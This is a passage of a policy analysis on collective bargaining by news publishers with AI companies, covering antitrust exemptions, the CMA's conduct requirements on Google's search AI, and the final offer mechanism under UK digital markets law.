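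The Cairncross Review used an earlier case in Germany to argue against joint bargaining. After a 2013 law gave press publishers a new right over online extracts, the collective body VG Media demanded payment from Google. In 2014 Google said it would stop showing extracts from those publishers' articles, and most of them soon let it use the extracts for free. Axel Springer held out with four of its titles but gave in after about two weeks, when traffic from Google's search results to those sites had fallen by almost 40%. The publishers gave in because they needed the readers Google sent them more than Google needed their extracts. They had already combined, so legal permission to do so would not have helped them.

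Germany's 2017 press cooperation rule is broader but has a different purpose. It lets publishers cooperate commercially, for instance in printing or selling advertising, if this makes them better able to compete with other media. It does not set up a negotiation with any particular party. EU competition law still applies if the cooperation may affect trade between member states, as a joint licence for a multinational AI company easily could.

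South Africa's competition regulator spent two years examining how digital platforms affect news media. It supported letting publishers negotiate jointly with AI companies, but the most concrete result in its November 2025 report was a settlement with Google worth R688 million (about £30 million) over five years. The regulator obtained that money through its own inquiry, and publishers did not need an exemption to receive it.

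### The White House recommendation

The United States has come close to exempting publishers. Members of Congress first introduced the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act in 2018. Early versions gave publishers only a temporary safe harbour from antitrust law. By 2022 the bill also required the largest platforms to negotiate in good faith and let some publishers take them to final offer arbitration. It excluded publishers with 1,500 or more full-time employees, which ruled out the biggest national newspapers. The bill would also have let publishers withhold their content together, which the Australian class exemption does not allow.

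A Senate committee approved the bill in 2022 and again in 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it. Supporters tried to add it to the annual defence bill in December 2022, but congressional leaders left it out after Meta threatened to remove news from its platform.

On 20 March 2026 the Trump administration revived part of the idea when its *National Policy Framework* (2026) recommended that Congress consider letting rights holders "collectively negotiate compensation from AI providers, without incurring antitrust liability". The proposal covers all rights holders, so musicians and novelists could benefit as well as newspapers. A narrower 2023 bill, the Protect Working Musicians Act, would have let independent musicians negotiate collectively with streaming services and AI developers.

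The White House added that such legislation should not say when or whether an AI company needs a licence. Baker Botts' *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* described the plan as permissive, because it would remove a legal barrier without requiring anyone to buy a licence. The plan offers less than the 2022 bill did.

The administration's other policies make the proposal worth even less to publishers. In the same document, the administration said it believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful, although it wanted the courts to decide. In September, newspapers suing OpenAI attacked the Justice Department's support for the company on this point, according to MediaPost's *Newspapers* (2026). If the courts agree that training is lawful, American publishers could have permission to negotiate together over a use that doesn't require their consent.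 They could still sell access to their work for grounding, especially if they could keep AI systems away from new articles, but their archives would be worth much less in negotiations over training.

Congress does not appear to have passed an exemption for rights holders by early December 2026. AI companies have separately asked it for immunity from antitrust law so that they can coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase, quoted in the headline, implies that the companies want to protect themselves from new competitors. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, connected a similar effort in the Senate with the debate over AI safety. Neither report concerns payment for journalism, but the administration could also be suspicious of large publishers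 that seek immunity.

### The case for an exemption

Supporters of an exemption start from the difference in size between AI companies and publishers. In the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*, David Buttle, speaking personally and not for SPUR, describes the buyers as "a handful of players with endless resources" and the news industry as fragmented. The CMA found a similar imbalance in 2021, writing that publishers must deal with the large platforms but that no platform depends on any single publisher.

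This argument is strong for a local news site that depends on Google for its readers, but weaker for the New York Times in a negotiation with a new AI company. In *¿Negociación a través del derecho de la competencia?*, the Spanish translation of a University of Glasgow working paper, Eben (2026) observed that press publishers account for a significant share of the AI licensing deals made public so far. Eben suggested that they may need less help to organise than creators who are scattered across the internet with no large associations to represent them. An exemption only for newspapers would therefore help a group that is already relatively good at making deals.

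The second argument is that journalism benefits people who never pay for it. Karen Rønde, who runs the Danish publishers' collective body, told the Reuters Institute that joint negotiation was about democracy as well as fair pay. The section 9 exemption mostly doesn't count such wider benefits, but Parliament and ministers can. They could decide that keeping a reporter at a town council justifies higher costs for an AI company's users. This is the best reason to ask politicians for an exemption instead of waiting for a tribunal to apply section 9.

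Politicians would still have to ask whether higher licence fees were a good way to pay for that reporter, since a publisher could spend the money on dividends or celebrity news. A direct grant would more reliably fund local reporting, although many journalists would dislike depending on the government they report on. Eben doubts that competition law can solve the industry's financial problem and thinks the problem needs a wider public policy response.

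### Who would pay and who would gain

The Cairncross Review warned that joint bargaining could raise prices, help established firms and harm start-ups. An exemption could avoid most of this harm by allowing joint bargaining only with the largest buyers, as the Australian code and the American bill do. British legislators would have to decide which buyers to include. Google already has a special status under UK law because of its position in search. OpenAI and Anthropic do not, but publishers want to negotiate with them too. A threshold based on the number of users would be easier for publishers to apply than one based on market power, but it might include a popular company with no particular advantage over newspapers.

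Large publishers might also take most of the money. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google had agreed to pay a group of 121 French publishers $76 million over three years. Annual fees ranged from $13,741 for a local publisher to $1.3 million for Le Monde, nearly 95 times as much. A small publisher can therefore belong to a successful group and still receive too little to employ a reporter. The gap does not prove that the division was unfair, because Le Monde has a far larger audience and newsroom.

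The law can influence how a group divides its income. Canada reserved most of Google's annual payment for newspapers and online publishers by capping private broadcasters' share at 30% and the public broadcaster's at 7%. Publishers within each category receive money according to how many journalists they employ or commission. A similar rule in Britain would direct more money towards reporting than a formula based on clicks or uses in AI answers. It would also give the BBC and Sky News less reason to join, and if they stayed out, an AI company could use their coverage instead of the group's.

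### Why permission may not be enough

An exemption removes a risk for sellers but does not give buyers a reason to negotiate. Bar-Isaac and Withers consider this the main weakness of all such measures. The Danish publishers sought mediation or arbitration with companies including Meta, TikTok and OpenAI, but Rønde said many chose not to take part. The publishers have since gone to court.

Withholding content together would give a group more power, but governments are understandably reluctant to allow it. If Parliament permitted joint talks but prohibited boycotts, publishers would save on legal fees and might learn what a reasonable offer looks like, but AI companies could still buy from somebody else. If Parliament permitted boycotts too, AI companies might have to pay more, but their users could lose access to reliable British news during a dispute. Canadians have experienced something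 similar since August 2023, when Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram to avoid paying for it.

Requiring the buyer to negotiate can work without a general exemption for sellers. In 2019 Google said it would show previews of French publishers' articles only if they let it do so for free. The French competition authority considered this a possible abuse of Google's dominant position and ordered it to negotiate in good faith. It later fined Google €500 million for failing to comply. The order applied only to Google, and it depended on a legal right to payment that British publishers do not have in the same form.

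A small exemption would be the easiest for Britain to justify. Parliament or the CMA could let local and specialist publishers below a fixed turnover offer a joint licence to the largest AI companies, while keeping the right to sell separately. This would do little harm, but would probably raise little money unless AI companies already wanted the content. An exemption for the national newspapers would pose much greater risks to competition and would still leave OpenAI free to refuse. If publishers can get only one measure from the government, they would be wiser to ask for a duty on powerful buyers to offer fair terms than for permission to approach those buyers as a group.

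## Relying on the CMA's powers over Google instead

The CMA can make Google offer publishers fair terms because Google has strategic market status in search, but it has not yet used that power. In June 2026 it took the more limited step of giving publishers a way to keep their articles out of Google's AI while staying in its ordinary search results. The CMA expects this to help each publisher negotiate a better deal on its own. This approach creates far fewer competition problems than an exemption for joint bargaining, because publishers don't have to agree on anything and continue to compete with one another.

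### Google's strategic market status

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can give strategic market status to a firm that has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. The firm need not have done anything wrong. The CMA began investigating Google in January 2025 and gave it this status on 10 October, according to the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services*.

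Designation allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements on Google, but does not itself change what Google must do. Conduct requirements are binding rules intended to ensure fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The Act lists the permitted types of rule, and the CMA must consult on each rule and show that it is proportionate. If Google breaks a rule, the CMA can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

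### What publishers can withhold

The first of these rules, the publisher conduct requirement, dates from 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* applies the requirement to all content Google collects with its search crawler, including content Google then uses in AI products outside search. Google must let publishers withhold this content from training and grounding.

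| Google's use of an article | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Training its generative AI models | Google-Extended, an existing setting | 3 December 2026 |
| Grounding outside search, such as in the Gemini assistant | Google-Extended | 3 December 2026 |
| Grounding in search, for whole sections of a site | New search control | 3 December 2026 |
| Grounding in search, for single pages | New search control | 3 March 2027 |

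The search features include AI Overviews, which are summaries above many search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. Publishers anywhere in the world can use the controls, but Google has to respect them only in answers shown to people in the UK. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) said in August that Google was already introducing parts of the new system. The main deadline passed only in the first week of December, so it is too early to judge how well the controls work.

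Training includes fine-tuning, which the CMA's January proposal did not cover. Publishers had warned that Google could otherwise fine-tune its models on articles they had withheld from grounding. Google does not have to remove articles that its search models have already learned from. It must not pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may still get the site's articles from open-source datasets whose compilers obtained them legally.

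A publisher might want to let Gemini use its articles for grounding but not for training. It cannot do this with the required controls alone, because Google-Extended covers both. Google opposed separate controls, arguing that publishers could allow grounding to keep their traffic while refusing the training that makes the products possible. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) found no evidence that separate controls for grounding and training were needed. The CMA also decided against separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because too many options could confuse publishers. Many publishers wanted Google to use one crawler for search and another for AI. The CMA thought this would work about as well as the new controls but cost considerably more.

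### Search rankings, usage data and attribution

Google must not punish a publisher for opting out. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain that Google should not deliberately move the publisher down its ordinary search results, remove the short extracts below its links, or change how its links are displayed so that they attract fewer clicks. But the CMA accepts that opting out may indirectly affect rankings in ways Google cannot fully control. A publisher that lost traffic after opting out might therefore find it hard to prove that Google had retaliated. On 17 June the CMA added a separate requirement for Google to rank search results fairly and give businesses an effective way to raise concerns.

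Google must also tell each publisher how often its AI search features display the publisher's content, how many users click through, and what percentage of displays lead to a click. It must identify the visits that come from these features so that publishers can check, for example, whether those readers buy subscriptions. Google may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

These figures cover much less than SPUR's telemetry standard. They correspond roughly to SPUR's presentation event and one kind of engagement, the click. Google does not have to report how often it retrieved an article or used it for grounding without displaying it, and the figures do not cover Gemini outside search. Publishers asked for data on how often Google crawls their pages and why, partly to help them negotiate, but the CMA did not require Google to provide it. A newspaper that wanted to charge Google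 for every use of its articles would still have to negotiate for the data it needed.

The attribution rule requires Google to take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach the original. It leaves the design to Google. The CMA dropped an earlier suggestion that Google should credit any source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, because it would be difficult to determine which sources had done so.

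Google must report to the CMA on its compliance every six months in the first year, then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. The CMA will also look at how many publishers use the controls and whether Google makes more deals with them.

### Why an opt-out may not lead to payment

The requirement does not oblige Google to pay publishers or negotiate with them, but it allows Google to make an agreement with a publisher about how the publisher uses the controls. Google could therefore pay a newspaper to keep its articles available, and the CMA hopes the new controls will encourage such deals.

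Whether they do depends on what a publisher gains by leaving AI Overviews. Suppose a newspaper earns £5 million a year from readers who arrive through ordinary search results and £300,000 from readers who click on links in AI Overviews. AI Overviews also answer questions that would otherwise have brought it visits worth £1 million. If the newspaper could keep its work out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google altogether, it would lose £5.3 million. With the new control, it loses only the £300,000.

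If Google cannot answer those questions without the newspaper, the newspaper recovers the £1 million and is £700,000 better off by opting out. It should then refuse any payment below £700,000 to stay. But if Google can answer from a rival's report, the newspaper recovers nothing and loses £300,000, so it would do better to stay in without payment. The control lets the newspaper opt out of AI and stay in search, but it does not make the newspaper's articles harder to replace. It should therefore help publishers of exclusive stories more than those whose stories are available elsewhere. If newspapers agreed to opt out together to overcome this problem, that would be a collective boycott.

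Early research on AI Overviews gives some idea of the traffic at stake. *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a white paper by the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, describes one study which found that AI Overviews reduced daily visits to English-language Wikipedia articles by about 15%, and another which found that they increased engagement on Reddit. A news publisher cannot work out from either result how many readers it would recover by opting out.

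Some respondents to the CMA's consultation doubted that publishers could realistically leave such a prominent part of the search page. DMG Media, the Daily Mail's publisher, and the consumer group Which? asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms. Cohen and Davies argued that an opt-out would fail and that Britain needed a mandatory licensing scheme. The CMA still thought the controls would improve publishers' bargaining position, but it promised to monitor whether publishers could get fair payment.

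### When the CMA might act on payment

In June 2025 the CMA (2025) identified fair payment for publishers as a concern about Google's bargaining position. But in January 2026 it said it would wait 12 months to see the effect of the controls before deciding whether to act on fair and reasonable terms (*Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK*, 2026). Impress and the Independent Media Association called the delay "not only disappointing but dangerous", because some publishers they represented relied on search for up to 90% of their traffic.

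The CMA did not say when the 12 months would start. If it counts from January 2026, it will decide before publishers have the page-level control. If it counts from the main compliance deadline, it will not decide until December 2027.

By June the CMA was less committed to waiting. After Google announced in May that it would build more AI into search, the CMA said it would bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value between Google and publishers" if needed. In September the CMA (2026) updated its proposals to help people choose a search provider on Android phones and in Chrome. As of early December 2026, it had announced no steps towards a rule on payment.

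The CMA would have good reason not to wait if AI Overviews expanded quickly while few publishers opted out. But publishers might stay because they value the visits they get from AI Overviews, or because they would lose even more by leaving. The CMA would have to ask them why they stayed. It could not infer the reason from the number of deals either, since Google might pay only a few large newspapers.

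### How the final offer mechanism works

If the CMA did require Google to offer fair terms, the two sides might still disagree about the price. The final offer mechanism is the Act's last resort for such disputes. Section 38, *Power to adopt final offer mechanism*, allows the CMA to use it only after several things have happened:

1. The CMA imposes a conduct requirement to trade on fair and reasonable terms.
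2. Google breaches the requirement, and the CMA makes an enforcement order telling it to comply.
3. Google breaches that order by failing to agree fair payment terms with a publisher.
4. The CMA concludes that none of its other powers under the digital markets rules could solve the problem within a reasonable time.

The publisher conduct requirement does not meet even the first step, because the CMA based it on other parts of the Act. Google could ignore every opt-out without triggering the mechanism, although the CMA could fine Google for doing so. Publishers want the CMA to interpret the fourth condition generously. The News Media Association asked it to say that a reasonable time would not generally be much longer than six months.

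When all the conditions are met, the CMA starts the process with a formal notice to both sides. Section 40 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024) requires the notice to describe the breach and the transaction and set a date for offers. Google must submit the payment terms it considers fair and reasonable, and the CMA invites the publisher to do the same. The transaction can be Google's use of the publisher's content, so the two sides do not need an existing contract. The CMA can demand information from either side and share it with the other.

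Section 41, which the legal information service Better Regulation reproduces, then requires the CMA to put one of the offers into effect, and it cannot choose a figure between them. If only one side submits terms, those terms apply. The CMA can stop the process in limited circumstances, such as when the two sides reach a deal.

As in Australia, this procedure discourages extreme offers, but the strength of the effect depends on how well each side can predict the CMA's decision. Suppose both sides expect the CMA to choose the offer closer to its own estimate of a fair annual fee, and think this estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between £2 million and £6 million. If Google offers £2 million and the publisher asks for £6 million, each has an even chance of winning, and the publisher can expect £4 million on average. If the publisher asks for £7 million instead, its chance falls to 37.5%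 and its average to £3.875 million. If it asks for £5 million, its chance rises to 62.5%, but its average is again £3.875 million. The publisher therefore does best by asking for £6 million and, by the same reasoning, Google does best by offering £2 million.

If better usage data narrowed the likely range to between £3.5 million and £4.5 million, the best offers would move to those two figures. Reliable data would therefore bring the sides closer even if the CMA never had to choose.

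### Whether publishers can make a joint offer

Section 39 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA invite publishers to submit a single offer if it considers them capable of acting jointly. The publishers must either all be parties to the same transaction with Google or have separate transactions to which the same payment terms could apply.

Publishers can receive different payments under the same terms. Suppose a group proposes 0.1p each time Google displays an article, and the CMA chooses that offer. A national newspaper with 500 million displays a year would receive £500,000, and a local paper with 2 million would receive £2,000. Publishers that would earn more from a fixed fee might prefer to make their own offers.

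Publishers would have to discuss prices to prepare a joint offer. Section 39 does not mention the Chapter I prohibition, but the CMA could hardly penalise publishers for doing what it had invited them to do. The invitation would not protect discussions that began before the CMA issued it, or an agreement to ask OpenAI for the same rate. If SPUR's members took part, they should keep discussions of the joint offer separate from the coalition's ordinary meetings and include only the publishers on the CMA's list.

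The process would be slow. The publisher requirement took more than ten months to go from proposal to the main compliance deadline. If the CMA proposed a fair-terms requirement in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, Google would have to comply from about the end of that year. The CMA normally has six months to investigate a breach and another six to complete the final offer process, so it might not set a payment before the end of 2028, less than two years before Google's current designation ends in October 2030. The mechanism could still encourage earlier deals, much as the threat of Australia's bargaining code did.

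### France's order to negotiate

The French competition authority addressed payment directly by ordering Google to negotiate with publishers over previews of their articles. French publishers already had a specific right over online uses of their articles, based on a 2019 EU directive. The Paris Court of Appeal held that this right did not guarantee payment but did require meaningful negotiations about it.

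Even with that right and a regulator prepared to enforce it, French publishers had to wait years. The regulator issued its order in 2020 and fined Google €500 million in 2021 for breaching it. In 2022 Google promised to make payment offers within three months of a request and to accept arbitration if talks failed. In 2024 the regulator fined Google another €250 million for breaking some of its promises.

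The 2024 decision concerned AI as well as previews. According to the ICLE, the authority found that Google had used publishers' content in its Bard chatbot, later renamed Gemini, without telling them. Publishers also had no technical way to refuse without affecting how their content appeared in other Google products. The authority concluded that this had weakened their position in negotiations over payment.

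French publishers had a right to negotiate with Google but no practical way to keep their articles out of its AI. British publishers are getting that opt-out, but without the right to negotiate. The French experience suggests that they will need both, and that the CMA should expect to enforce any duty on Google to offer fair terms more than once.

A British duty to offer fair terms would follow from Google's strategic market status. The CMA could not simply copy the French case, because Britain did not adopt the 2019 directive. In July 2026 the French authority also ordered Meta to negotiate in good faith with news publishers, after accusing the company of imposing its own method of calculating payments and withholding information that publishers needed to assess its offers.

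### Whether payment is a matter for copyright law

Magali Eben questions whether competition authorities should try to fix these negotiations while copyright law is still unsettled. Eben is a senior lecturer in competition law at the University of Glasgow and deputy director of CREATe, a research centre there. According to CREATe's *New working paper* (2026), she asks whether authorities are reshaping the bargaining process without fully considering what rights publishers will turn out to have.

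The effect of the British controls depends on whether the courts decide that grounding requires a publisher's permission. If they do, the opt-out will mainly help publishers use a right they already have. Otherwise, it will give publishers a power over Google that they do not have over anyone else. A fair price for grounding could be very different in the two cases, and the CMA might have to set one before the courts rule.

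The ICLE goes further and argues that copyright law should govern whether AI companies may use publishers' work and on what terms. Its white paper describes three situations in which AI summaries could reduce publishers' traffic but competition law would offer little help. A new AI company with no market power might provide the summaries. Google might offer them in a product separate from its search engine. Or Google might license content from only a few publishers. The ICLE thinks competition authorities should worry more about whether Google is using search to give its own AI an advantage over rival assistants.

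The ICLE also told the CMA that the opt-out could mean Google needed publishers' effective consent for grounding, while its AI rivals had to follow only copyright law. Google made a similar complaint. The CMA replied that its rule addressed problems arising from Google's position in search and was independent of copyright policy. It promised to review the rule if it became inconsistent with that policy.

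The CMA has the better argument about Google, because copyright is of little use to a publisher that cannot realistically refuse Google's terms. French publishers had a legal right designed for this kind of dispute, but Google negotiated only after a competition authority made it do so. With clearer copyright law, British publishers would know what they can sell, but they would still depend on Google's search results.

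The ICLE's objection is much stronger for the rest of the AI market. Neither the opt-out nor the final offer mechanism applies to OpenAI or Anthropic unless the CMA designates them too. The CMA took about nine months to designate Google, and to designate another company it would have to show that the company's market power was substantial and entrenched. That would be difficult while several AI companies are competing for the same users. Publishers' bargaining position with these companies will depend mainly on copyright law, their ability to block crawlers, and how much each company needs their articles.
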